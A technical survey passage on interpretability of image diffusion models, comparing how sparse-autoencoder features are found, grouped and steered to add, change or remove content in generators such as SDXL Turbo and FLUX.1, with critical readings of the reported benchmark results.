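The first bracket on the right is exactly the dense steering edit, so the SAE edit approaches dense steering as the number of features grows, apart from the details that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Dense steering also transfers those details and needs no trained dictionary.

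An SAE adds the ability to transfer only part of the difference. Lowering the strength of dense steering weakens every part of the edit equally. With separate features, a user could in principle transfer the pig's snout without its colour. Partial edits like this earn little credit on RIEBench, which scores each result against the complete edit prompt.

### A disagreement about the composition block

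Among the transferred features, those from up.0.1 dominate when the edit changes colour, material, background or style, and those from up.0.0 dominate in the other categories. This broadly agrees with the case studies. Mid.0 contributes few features, which is consistent with its subtle effects.

Surprisingly, RIEBench also seldom selects down.2.1. Switching this block off changes the picture almost as much as switching off up.0.1, and its features have some of the strongest effects in the painting tool, so one would expect it to matter at least for changing an object or a pose.

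The design of the benchmark may explain much of this. The two generations start from the same noise and have nearly identical prompts, so their compositions will often be similar. A composition feature that is equally active in both has a difference of zero and ranks low, however strongly changing it would affect the picture. Surkov and colleagues treat a low count for mid.0 as a sign of low causal impact, but the counts measure where the two generations differ and can't establish causal impact on their own for either block. A more direct test would be to transfer features from one block at a time and measure how far each transfer moves the picture towards the edit prompt.

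## Diffusion transformers, and when during generation to intervene

In SDXL's U-Net, an experimenter can choose a block partly by its role, such as composition or texture. This choice is harder in a diffusion transformer, because its blocks all have the same structure and work at the same resolution. These models also usually take several steps to generate a picture, and a feature that moves an object when set in the first step may do nothing in the last, so the experimenter has to choose a range of steps as well as a block.

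### Blocks without obvious roles

The best-studied case is FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), the model represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 patches, each with its own vector (a token), and the prompt as 512 text tokens. The first 19 blocks use separate weights for image and text tokens, which exchange information only through attention. The remaining 38 blocks use the same weights for both.

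Each block adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. An SAE trained on this total can't show which block produced a feature, unlike Surkov and colleagues' SAEs, which were each trained on the updates from a single block.

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, looked for differences between layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in DiT, an early diffusion transformer. They added noise to photographs, ran them through each network, and trained SAEs on the activations of several layers. They also trained small classifiers to recognize pet breeds from the same layers:

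| Network | Layer | Accuracy, little noise | Accuracy, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | second block of the enlarging half | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DiT | block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

In the U-Net, SAE features from the bottleneck, where the resolution is lowest, grouped the pets by posture and position in the frame. Features from the upsampling half grouped them by breed, and features from an even later layer grouped them by textures such as grass. In DiT, the middle block had the clearest breed features, and Kim and colleagues found no features for posture or composition in earlier or later blocks.

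Their main score for SAE features is hard to interpret. They number the breeds and take the standard deviation of the numbers among a feature's top ten images, so confusing breeds 1 and 2 raises the score less than confusing breeds 1 and 30. Ten random photographs from the dataset's 37 breeds would score about 10. The five DiT blocks they tested scored between 9.1 and 10.2, and the best U-Net layer scored 8.6, so the differences are small. The classifiers are better evidence that the middle of DiT contains detailed information about the subject.

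Kim and colleagues also found that the main directions of variation follow the outlines of objects in the U-Net but not in DiT. Masks may still be useful in a transformer, because the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that describe objects. Shabalin and colleagues found SAE features in FLUX.1 that cover specific things such as hats and faces.

### Two kinds of dictionary for FLUX.1

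In FLUX.1, a few dozen directions account for most of the variance in the activations, which at first made SAEs very hard to train. More than 99% of the features in Shabalin and colleagues' first SAEs were dead, although the SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance. Fewer than 1,000 features were live, and these seemed interpretable but were concentrated in the same few directions. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance brought the share of dead features below 30%.

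They trained most of their SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model that can generate a picture in one step. They worked mainly at layer 18, the last block with separate weights for text and image. They compared the SAEs with Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors in the training data, adding one whenever the existing dictionary reconstructs it poorly. ITDA has no trained encoder, so a search procedure finds the combination of entries that best fits each new activation. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and each entry comes from a known patch of a training picture.

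ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. To compare how interpretable the features were, Shabalin and colleagues gave Gemini pictures with a feature's active areas painted blue and asked it to describe the pattern. Gemini then judged whether the description fitted individual pictures. SAE and ITDA features had similar accuracy, and both generally did better than the model's own neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. The paper shows these results only as histograms, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

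Manual inspection showed that ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, whereas SAE features more often represented concrete objects. The accuracy scores also did not measure this difference, which matters for steering. The description "red areas" can be as accurate as "hats", but a user who wants to add a hat needs the hat feature. The steering experiments used only SAE features.

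### An anime feature that needs a cartoon

Shabalin and colleagues steered image generation by adding a feature's decoder direction to a rectangle of image tokens. The effect often matched the pictures that most activated the feature, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

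They suggest that images may have a "localized feature space", where "localized" refers to a neighbourhood of similar images, not to one part of a picture. The anime direction would then distinguish between kinds of cartoon but could not turn a photograph into a cartoon. On their account, a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits what the earlier layers have produced.

Other explanations are possible. The added vector may have been too weak for "A person". The SAE's training data came only from pure noise, but the steering covered several steps, most of which start from a partly formed picture. The word "person" also stays in the text tokens, and the 38 blocks after layer 18 can still use it. One feature and two prompts show that context matters, but not how often. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues added tiger stripes to a pirate's face, so some features do work on unrelated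 subjects.

Mazur and colleagues found one way in which context can block a change. They used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict the output of part of a block from its input, and traced how features in FLUX.1 Schnell influence one another. One text feature, active on the word "dog", appeared to hold down the features for cats. They tested this on 36 pictures of dogs:

- Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 pictures, but a cat appeared in only one.
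- Reversing the feature that holds down cats, and leaving the dog features alone, never produced a cat.
- Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 pictures.

The combined edit used different strengths from the separate ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, features activated by "A person" might similarly cancel the added style, which could explain the anime result, though nobody has tested this. More generally, Xu and colleagues note that interpreting a feature does not establish whether it can be used to control generation.

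Removing things was even harder. Shabalin and colleagues sometimes succeeded by subtracting features, but this removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts. In their published examples, they steered only the first five of seven steps because steering all seven left noticeable artefacts.

### Layout first, then style, then texture

The most direct evidence about when to intervene comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is a U-Net. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They named each feature after the objects whose outlines matched the region where it was active in generated pictures.

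They used these names to predict where objects would end up. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the positions where related features were active and compared them with the object's outline in the finished picture. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was already about 0.26 at the first step, when the denoiser's own estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognizable. The predictions improved until about the middle of generation and then levelled off.

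To test control over layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them everywhere else. To test control over style, they added a single feature, such as "cartoon" or "painting", across the whole picture. They made each edit in the first 40% of generation, the next 40% or the last 20%.

| When they edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style | LPIPS change from the style edit |
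|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

An object would land in the intended quarter of the image 25% of the time by chance, so late edits had no control over layout and middle edits had little. One middle-stage edit was meant to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the top left turned into a book. By then the model had apparently fixed the objects' positions but not fully determined what they were.

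The style percentages need more careful interpretation, because any rise in CLIP similarity to the style, however small, counted as a success. The average rise was 0.021 in the middle stage and only 0.006 or 0.007 in the others. Early edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, which explains their high LPIPS. Late edits changed only fine texture.

The stages differed in more than timing. For layout, Tinaz and colleagues used a strength setting of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late. They suggest the early value had to be large because information bypasses the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted guidance pass. The late edits also covered half as many steps as the others. Because each stage had its own SAE, they had to match style features across stages by the similarity of their names, so the early "painting" feature may have been a poor one.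 The broad order of layout, style and texture is convincing, but the exact boundaries could move with a different setup.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this order. Their features separated broad object categories best at a moderate noise level, and pet breeds best when almost no noise remained. Fine distinctions therefore seem to become available later in generation than coarse ones.

Tinaz and colleagues expected other architectures to behave similarly, and Mazur and colleagues found a comparable shift in FLUX.1 Schnell. They traced what contributed to 20 image features at each of the model's four steps. Text tokens accounted for 89.9% of the contributions at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures when they did it during the first two steps, and from none when they did it during the last two.

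This experiment's result applies only to edits of the text tokens. By the third step, the cat may be represented mainly in the image tokens, where an edit could still change its fur or colour. The timing also varies between models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text still accounted for about 36% of the contributions at the last step examined, compared with 6% in the slower FLUX.1 Dev. Mazur and colleagues compared the models at matching noise levels, which is safer than assuming that the halfway step has the same noise level in every model.

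These findings suggest why it helped to stop steering FLUX.1 after five of seven steps. Steering in the late steps has little effect on the anime style but can still disturb the texture. Stopping early can also let the remaining steps repair earlier damage. An edit that should keep the layout needs to be weak or absent in the early steps, as with Kamenetsky and colleagues' text-encoder sliders.

Shabalin and colleagues found that activation lengths in FLUX.1 vary by about a factor of ten over the generation steps, so adding the same vector at every step causes a much larger relative change at some steps than at others. Scaling the edit to the typical activation length at each step can correct for this.

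### Following a feature from step to step

A concept's features can change during generation, so choosing the right steps may not be enough. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary on four blocks of SDXL over all 50 steps and recorded the five features that best represented a concept at each step. In the composition block, the average overlap with the first step's set fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation. For concepts such as "train" and "horse", features in the composition block also faded while features in the style block grew stronger.

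Surkov and colleagues found that active features overlap heavily from one step to the next. Both results can be true, since small changes between neighbouring steps add up over 50 steps. A user can safely keep the same feature for a few steps, but the best feature for "horse" at step 5 may not be the best at step 40.

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, deal with a related problem, which is that the activations themselves look different at different noise levels. A plain SAE has to use the same encoder for all of them. TIDE first adjusts the activation $x$ according to the step $t$:

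$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big)+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift for each step, and an ordinary TopK SAE then encodes the scaled and shifted activations. This is meant to let one feature represent the same thing throughout generation, even if its raw activations grow or drift.

Huang and colleagues tested this on PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks. On new pictures, the average squared reconstruction error fell by about 19%, but the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. A simpler change, training on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens, had already raised the plain SAE's similarity from 0.935 to 0.962.

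They also measured how much inserting the autoencoder into the generator reduces image quality. In the default setup, a plain SAE raised FID from 7.30 to 7.93, while TIDE raised it only to 7.45. But in block 27, where they recommend using TIDE, the plain SAE did better, with 7.34 against 7.64. TIDE's advantage is therefore inconsistent, and it matters less for additive edits and for edits that restore the reconstruction error.

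Mazur and colleagues give stronger evidence for taking the denoising step into account. Without a similar adjustment, their transcoders for FLUX.1's text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

For steering with TIDE, Huang and colleagues edit block 27, the second to last. Their examples include removing Rococo decoration, making a person older and changing the shape of a building. An edit this late can still change a building's shape because the output of each step is the input to the next, so the edit affects every block at the next step. Huang and colleagues prefer late blocks because inserting the autoencoder there does the least damage, whereas in block 4 it raised FID by 3.19. But an error in block 4 has 24 more blocks in which to grow, so the smaller damage in late blocks doesn't show that their features are the most useful. Kim and colleagues'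 classifier results suggest that the most useful features are in the middle of the network.

TIDE's dictionary uses the same decoder direction for a feature at every step, whereas Yeung and colleagues let the direction change between steps. They use a linear model to predict each step's activation from the previous one and keep only the prediction error. One SAE then encodes the whole sequence of errors, so each feature has a single activation for the sequence and a different decoder vector for each step.

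To test whether the features record when something changed, they switched the prompt partway through generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier picked the correct switching point out of four 45% of the time, compared with 31% when using features from an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequence. In a diffusion transformer with three possible points, five features were enough for 62% accuracy, compared with 54% for a dictionary like TIDE's. The higher accuracy did not lead to clearly better steering, and most of the differences between the designs were within the margin of error.

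### Video generators

In a video generator, the tokens cover time as well as space. Attention connects patches in different frames, so an edit to one frame can affect the others. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in transformer video generators to remove unwanted content.

They change the usual design in two main ways. Their encoder uses convolutions, so it processes each patch together with its neighbours in the same frame instead of on its own. They also divide the dictionary into one part for the background and one for the content to be removed. During training, they penalise sudden changes in the background features between frames to discourage flicker.

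Wang and colleagues find the features for a concept by comparing activations from pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. They then compute a new mask from those features at every denoising step, so the mask can follow an object as it moves through the video and as it takes shape from the noise. They argue that features found at a single step would not be enough, because the features shift from coarse structure to fine detail during generation.

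Wang and colleagues report 34.5% better removal accuracy than the strongest competing method. But each concept needs its own set of features, assigned before training, so users can't browse the dictionary for concepts that weren't included.

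## Choosing and grouping the features to set

To turn a green dress red, a user must first choose which features to set. The dictionaries that Xu and colleagues trained for this kind of edit each have 18,432 unnamed features. A language model can name them, but it has to write thousands of descriptions per dictionary, and some will be wrong. Surkov and colleagues chose features without names in RIEBench, but their method needs a second generated picture that already shows the target.

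Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, points out that much of the research involves interpreting a given feature, whereas a user starts with a concept and needs to find the features for it. Most methods for finding them are based on when each feature is active, though a few are based on how the image changes when the feature is changed.

### Comparing shares of activation

An obvious approach is to collect pictures of the concept and pictures of other things, then look for features that are more active on the first set. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, turned this into a score, which they use to decide what to switch off when a generator should stop drawing something. For feature $i$ and concept $c$,

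$$\text{score}(i,c)=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)}$$

where $\mu_i(c)$ is the feature's average activation on pictures of the concept and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average on the other pictures. Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activation in that set.

Suppose the concept is a pig, and the total activation across all features averages 100 units on pictures of pigs and 80 on pictures of other animals. A pig feature with 12 units on pigs and 1 on other animals scores $0.12-0.0125=0.1075$. A fur feature with 20 units on pigs and 16 on other animals scores $0.20-0.20=0$. Ranking by activation on pigs alone would put the fur feature first. Subtracting the raw activations would still give the fur feature a score of 4, only because the pig pictures have more activation overall.

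Dividing one average by the other can instead overrate features that contribute almost nothing to any picture. A feature that averages 0.1 units on pigs and 0.001 elsewhere has a ratio of 100, but its score here is about 0.001, so it ranks far below the pig feature.

Cywiński and Deja compute the score at each denoising step, from 80 prompts per object or 20 per style. Most features score close to zero and only a few score high, so each concept seems to have few features of its own. They keep the features that score above a percentile they tune for each concept.

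The result depends on the comparison pictures. If the pigs stand in mud and the other animals don't, a mud feature will score well. The score also measures where a feature is active rather than how it affects the image. Kulkarni and colleagues found that features with clear labels steered no better than the rest. According to research that Xu and colleagues cite, choosing features by their effect on the output can improve steering in language models.

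### Matching words to image patches

The relative-share score needs a new batch of pictures for every concept. Xu and colleagues built D-Scope so that a user can instead find features by typing a phrase such as "red dress". D-Scope can't compare text directly with a feature's decoder direction, because that direction lies in the denoiser's activation space. Instead, it compares the text with image patches that activate the feature, using SigLIP 2, which places images and text in a shared space.

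To build a search index, Xu and colleagues generate 10,000 pictures. For each feature, they take the 64 pictures in which it is most active and cut out a patch around the point where its activation peaks. SigLIP 2 turns the patches into vectors, and D-Scope averages these, giving more weight to stronger activations. The average becomes the feature's entry in the index. When a user types a request, D-Scope embeds it with SigLIP 2 and picks the feature whose entry has the highest cosine similarity to the request. D-Scope reuses the index for every request, and the user can look at a feature's patches before trusting the choice.

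A plain search for "red dress" may return a dress feature, which is no help if the picture already contains a dress. Xu and colleagues therefore also try a contrastive search. They subtract the embedding of a reference text, $q_{\text{base}}$, from that of the request, $q$:

$$r=\frac{t(q)-t(q_{\text{base}})}{\lVert t(q)-t(q_{\text{base}})\rVert}$$

The reference is "dress" if the original prompt gives no colour, and "green dress" if it asks for green.

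To see why this helps, suppose the shared space has only two dimensions, one for redness and one for dresses. "Red dress" is at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and "dress" is at $(0,\,1)$. In a plain search, a pure dress feature scores 0.8 and a pure red feature scores 0.6, so the dress feature ranks first. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves $(0.6,\,-0.2)$, and rescaling this to length 1 gives $(0.95,\,-0.32)$. The red feature now scores 0.95 and the dress feature scores −0.32.

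Xu and colleagues tested both searches on 1,000 cases, covering 100 target properties in ten contexts each. The edits include turning a wooden chair into a metal one, straight hair into curly hair, and a closed umbrella into an open one. In half the contexts, the original prompt specifies a conflicting property, as with the green dress.

They ran the cases on SANA-Sprint, on Nitro-1-PixArt, and on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. Each edit uses a single feature, added only inside the target object's outline. The table gives the average rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the request and the edited region. The two search columns are averages over 15 dictionaries, and the last column is for the best dictionary with contrastive search.

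| Generator | Plain search | Contrastive search | Dense direction | Best dictionary, share of dense gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 78% |
| SANA | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 86% |

A single feature can thus achieve up to 86% of the dense direction's gain, even though D-Scope uses only the text and its index. Computing the dense direction requires the activations of a picture that already shows the target.

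The comparison is somewhat biased towards D-Scope, because SigLIP 2 is used both to choose the feature and to score the result, but not to find the dense direction. For both methods, the gain in each case is the highest at any of ten strengths, so a randomly chosen feature would probably also show some gain by luck. Xu and colleagues give no score for such a feature.

By SigLIP 2 scores, contrastive search beat plain search in all 45 comparisons, which suggests that the choice of feature matters. Compared with plain search, it reduced the change outside the object for 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt but increased it for all 15 on SANA, so it did not reliably protect the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the patches show what activates a feature, while the change outside the object depends on what the feature's decoder direction adds to the model.

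Colours and textures were relatively easy to change. An object's state or shape was harder, probably for the same reason that RIEBench's edits failed to change poses.

### Good reconstruction with few usable features

D-Scope can only find features in its index, which includes only those active in at least 64 of the 10,000 pictures. Across the 30 dictionaries that Xu and colleagues used for steering, 41% of the features qualified. The smallest index had 373 of 18,432 features.

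To find out what determines this, Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, covering five layers in two generators, three ways of enforcing sparsity, and five ways of preparing the activations or initializing the SAE. The sparsity methods were the L1 penalty, TopK, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

One TopK SAE, trained on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, reached an explained variance of 0.9997, but only 1.5% of its features, about 280, were active in the last 256,000 activation vectors of training. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 of its features and found only one that was active in 64 of 1,000 test pictures. Most of the variation in this layer probably lies along a few directions, as Shabalin and colleagues found in FLUX.1, so a few hundred features are enough to reconstruct it.

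In all 30 matched comparisons between an early and a late layer, the late layer's SAE reconstructed its input less accurately but used more of its features. Choosing an SAE by explained variance could therefore lead a user to one that uses few of its features, leaving little to search.

One fix that takes little compute is to start the SAE's baseline at the mean activation or the geometric median (an average less sensitive to extreme values) instead of at zero. This increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison. For L1 and JumpReLU, it made the index 1.8 to 4.4 times larger and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. It did not consistently help TopK, whose indexes were already large.

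Beyond some point, indexing more features stops helping. On Nitro-1-PixArt, an L1 dictionary with 1,583 indexed features produced a gain of 0.023, while a TopK dictionary with 18,189 produced a gain of 0.019. Xu and colleagues recommend TopK for browsing features and L1 for steering, and recommend starting the baseline at an average for both. They trained each SAE only once, so some of the differences between dictionaries could be due to chance.

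### Choosing a feature by its effect

D-Scope and the relative-share score both assume that a feature's effect matches whatever activates it. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use the effect on the picture to make the choice. They train an SAE on the bottleneck of a diffusion model that generates faces. For a named concept such as "smiling", they then learn a linear map from the feature activations $z$ to a change in the model's activations:

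$$\Delta h=Wz+b$$

They train a separate map for each concept on 1,000 real images. The generator redraws each image with the change applied. CLIP embeds both versions, along with a text describing the original and a text describing the concept. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the shift between the two image embeddings points in the same direction as the shift between the two text embeddings. A penalty on pixel differences discourages other changes. They then take the features with the largest weights in $W$ as the features for smiling.

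To steer with the top feature $j$, He and colleagues add

$$\alpha\,z_j\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is that feature's column of $W$ and $\alpha$ is the strength. This column takes the place of the SAE's own decoder direction. The experiment therefore shows that feature $j$ is a good guide to where a trained "smile" vector should go and how strong it should be. It does not show that the feature's decoder direction would produce a smile.

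He et al. measure success with the editing precision ratio (EPR). A classifier scores the image for several attributes before and after the edit. EPR is the average size of the change in the target attribute's score, divided by the average size of the change in the other attributes' scores. A value of 1 means the target changed as much as the other attributes did on average. The ratio ignores the direction of the change, so an edit that removes a smile can score as well as one that adds a smile.

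In tests on 32 faces per attribute, CASL had the highest EPR of any method tested. It scored 4.47 for smiling, and the next best, the text-prompted editor SwiftEdit, scored 3.36. CASL's scores for the other four attributes were lower, from 2.16 for beards down to 1.06 for big noses, which means the big-nose edit was hardly specific to noses.

The number of features to use depends on the purpose. A classifier that used only the top feature recognized smiling faces 67% of the time, and one that used the top 16 was right 99% of the time. But when He and colleagues edited several features at once, precision fell, and fell further as they raised the strength. The lower-ranked features helped detect a smile, but editing them also changed other things about the face.

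### The smallest set that is good enough

ESSI, Baker's method, lets the number of features vary by concept and sets the strength automatically. It uses the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo, and works as follows:

1. The software generates 25 pictures of each object, and SAM 3 outlines the object in each one.
2. It ranks the features by the relative-share score, counting only activation inside the outlines, so the background plays no part.
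3. It trains a linear classifier to tell the object's cells from the background using only the top $k$ features. It looks for the smallest $k$, up to 64, that gives at least 95% of the accuracy of a classifier with all the features.
4. It trains another classifier, called a probe, on the block's raw activations and uses it to set the strength. For removal, it takes the weakest edit that leaves at most 5% of the object's cells recognizable. For insertion, it takes the weakest edit that makes at least 95% of another object's cells look like the target.

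Step 3 uses a binary search. The software tries 32 features, then 16 if those were enough or 48 if they weren't, and keeps halving the range. The search needs about six classifiers instead of 64, provided that adding features never makes the classifier worse. The last two steps use stored activations, so the search generates no more pictures.

Baker tested the same selected features on removal and insertion, using 20 kinds of object from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts. For removal, the model generates each object in 50 styles, and the edit succeeds if a classifier no longer recognizes the object. For insertion, the features are added inside the outline of a different object, for example a human in place of a flame, and the result is scored by EPR.

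The comparison includes SAeUron, CASL and two methods from language model research. The first, adaptive thresholding, repeatedly refits a classifier and drops the least useful features. The second, optimal sparse probing, searches for the best combination of up to eight features. Baker ran all the methods at the composition block, down.2.1, and also ran CASL at the bottleneck, where He and colleagues had applied it.

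The table shows results for two strengths, one set by the probe as in step 4 and one called "searched". To find the searched strength, Baker tried several removal strengths on generated pictures, kept the best, and reversed its sign for insertion. The last column counts the arithmetic operations needed to choose the features for one concept. For SAeUron, this count also includes the search for a strength.

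| Method | Removed, probe | Removed, searched | Insertion EPR, probe | Insertion EPR, searched | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 67.6% | 82.7% | 1.99 | 2.64 | 28 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 66.8% | 69.4% | 2.48 | 2.52 | 28 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 67.8% | 61.5% | 1.86 | 1.88 | 28 |
| SAeUron | 72.2% | 93.7% | 2.59 | 2.48 | 250,000 |
| CASL, composition block | 28.5% | 19.1% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56,300 |
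| CASL, bottleneck | 45.5% | 25.4% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 56,300 |

SAeUron was best at removal with either strength. With searched strengths, ESSI came second at removal and first at insertion. All the methods except CASL left other objects recognizable at least 97.8% of the time. Baker used one random seed and only 19 insertion pictures per object, so a difference as small as that between 2.64 and 2.52 may be due to chance.

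The results behind the averages differed widely between objects. With searched strengths, ESSI removed frogs and bears completely but hardly ever removed humans, while SAeUron removed humans in most pictures. With probe strengths, ESSI's insertion EPR was below 1 for six of the 20 objects, so those edits changed the scores for other objects more than the score for the target.

ESSI's main advantage is that it needs about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron to choose features, and 2,000 times fewer than CASL. But its best results depend on the searched strengths, and that search takes another 30,600 trillion operations. With the search included, ESSI needs about an eighth as many operations as SAeUron. Adaptive thresholding needs as little computation as ESSI. With probe strengths, the two methods had identical insertion scores for nine of the 20 objects, presumably because they had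 chosen the same features.

ESSI's probe is a weak point because it examines only one block, and later blocks or the prompt can restore the object. The target is to leave no more than 5% of the object's cells recognizable, yet about a third of the objects survived in the finished pictures. In an extreme case, setting the bird features to zero apparently met the probe's target, but nearly all the birds were still there. The stronger setting from the search removed almost all of them.

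CASL did far worse in Baker's tests than in those by He and colleagues. Baker suggests that the different generator and the greater variety of concepts caused this. Baker also had to choose the optimizer, learning rate and number of training steps, because He and colleagues do not report them.

Another possible reason is that CASL's edit, like rescaling, does nothing where the feature is off, as its formula shows. At the composition block, CASL's insertion score was exactly zero for 13 of the 20 objects, as expected if the chosen feature was inactive in all the pictures. While a face always has a mouth that can smile, a picture of a flame may have no active feature that CASL could use to add a human.

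### Grouping by direction

Choosing features is harder when an SAE splits one concept across many of them. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens to concepts that vary continuously, such as the direction a cat's head faces. In shattering, each feature covers part of the range, so one might respond to cats in profile and another to cats facing the viewer. In dilution, overlapping sets of features represent the same thing redundantly, and the set changes from picture to picture. The SAE can reconstruct its input well in either case, so explained variance does not reveal the problem.

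One solution is to build the groups into the dictionary. Block-sparse featurizers replace each direction with a small group of directions, and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* uses annotated objects to encourage each group to represent one thing. GGF requires annotations and a newly trained dictionary, as do the predefined concept blocks of El Harzli and colleagues.

Daujotas instead grouped the features of an existing SAE, one picture at a time. The software scales the decoder directions of the active features to length 1 and groups them with spherical k-means, which puts vectors pointing in similar directions together. Strongly active features have more influence on each group's centre.

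The algorithm has to be told how many groups to make, and a busy street needs more than a plain portrait. Daujotas tries a range of numbers and keeps the largest one that leaves every group with enough total activation, or "activation mass":

$$k=\max\Big\{k' : \min_{j\le k'}\sum_{i\in C_j} z_i\ge\tau\Big\}$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of features in group $j$, and $\tau$ is a minimum the user selects. Suppose a picture of a cat on a lawn has 100 units of total activation. Three groups might have 50, 30 and 20 units, four might have 50, 30, 13 and 7, and five might include one with 3. With $\tau=20$ the software makes three groups, and with $\tau=5$ it makes four. Daujotas found these two settings the most useful for this SAE, but other SAEs have activations on different scales and would need different values.

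The minimum keeps out groups that would barely change the picture. A user can then scale a whole group by a factor $g$, which changes the embedding by

$$(g-1)\sum_{i\in C_j} z_i\,d_i$$

This keeps the cat features in the proportions they had in the original picture, so the user does not have to balance them by hand. Daujotas found that the groups matched intuitive parts of a picture but did not measure how often.

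### Grouping by position in Paint With Ember

The clustering uses only the features' decoder directions, because a CLIP embedding has no positions. It groups the features for a cat's eyes and fur together only if their directions are similar. Inside a denoiser, the software can also use their location, since both are active in the same part of the picture.

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes a tool that does this, called Paint With Ember. It uses an SAE with 10,240 features on SDXL Turbo's composition block, down.2.1. For each picture, the software records how active every feature is in each of the 256 patches. It then approximates this table, $A$, as the product of two much smaller ones:

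$$A\approx SF,\qquad S\ge 0,\quad F\ge 0$$

This is non-negative matrix factorization. Each row of $F$ is a blend of features, called a factor, and each column of $S$ gives the strength of one factor in every patch. Because no entry of $F$ or $S$ can be negative, factors cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make each one a recognizable part of the scene.

Suppose three patches have activations $(4,2,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ on features for cat eyes, cat fur and grass. Two factors reproduce these activations exactly. The cat factor, $(2,1,0)$, has strengths of 2, 1 and 0 in the three patches, and the grass factor, $(0,0,1)$, has strengths of 0, 0 and 3. To replace the grass in the last patch with cat, a user sets the cat factor there to 2 and the grass factor to 0. This changes the patch's activations to $(4,2,0)$, which sets the eye and fur features together and in the right proportion.

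Painting, dragging and erasing in the tool change the strengths in $S$. A user can also change a blend in $F$. In one example, Goodfire adjusts the features of a boat factor to make it less of a sailboat and more of a ship with large sails. Unlike the k-means groups, factors can share features, so the same fur feature can belong to both a cat factor and a dog factor.

Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually give the most intuitive division of a picture. With three factors, one example image splits into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. A language model that can process images supplies these names. Some features represent positions, such as the top border, and tend to take up entire factors, which appear as stripes along the edges. Goodfire leaves those features out when finding the factors.

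The results could be unintuitive when the prompt conflicted with the painted factors, so after user tests Goodfire limited the prompt to setting the style. The tool also works without a prompt.

Goodfire's best argument for factors is the example of a cat's head. No single feature in its SAE seems to represent the whole head. Separate features represent things like cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around the face. Painting with the full blend of features produces a cat's head, but using only its strongest feature produces an odd creature.

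This seems to conflict with CASL, where one feature gave more precise edits than several, but the tasks are different. CASL changed one property of an existing face, while Goodfire built an object from scratch, which requires all its parts. The source of the additional features may also matter. Goodfire's had occurred together in a picture of a cat, whereas CASL's were the next ones in a ranking. It is unclear how often the strongest feature fails on its own, since Goodfire shows only this one comparison and reports that a single feature dominates many of the factors.

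## Turning features down to remove content

Turning down one feature is rarely enough to remove a bird from a picture, because the experimenter has to suppress everything in the generator that would otherwise produce the bird. Adding a bird takes only one sufficiently strong edit.

An SAE may split a concept between several features, so setting one to zero leaves the others active. Part of the concept can also be in the reconstruction error, which many methods add back unchanged. Other blocks also carry information about the concept, and the prompt still names it, so later blocks receive that word again at every step. This is probably why birds still appeared in Baker's tests when ESSI set their features to zero, and why the laptop in RIEBench reappeared elsewhere on the table.

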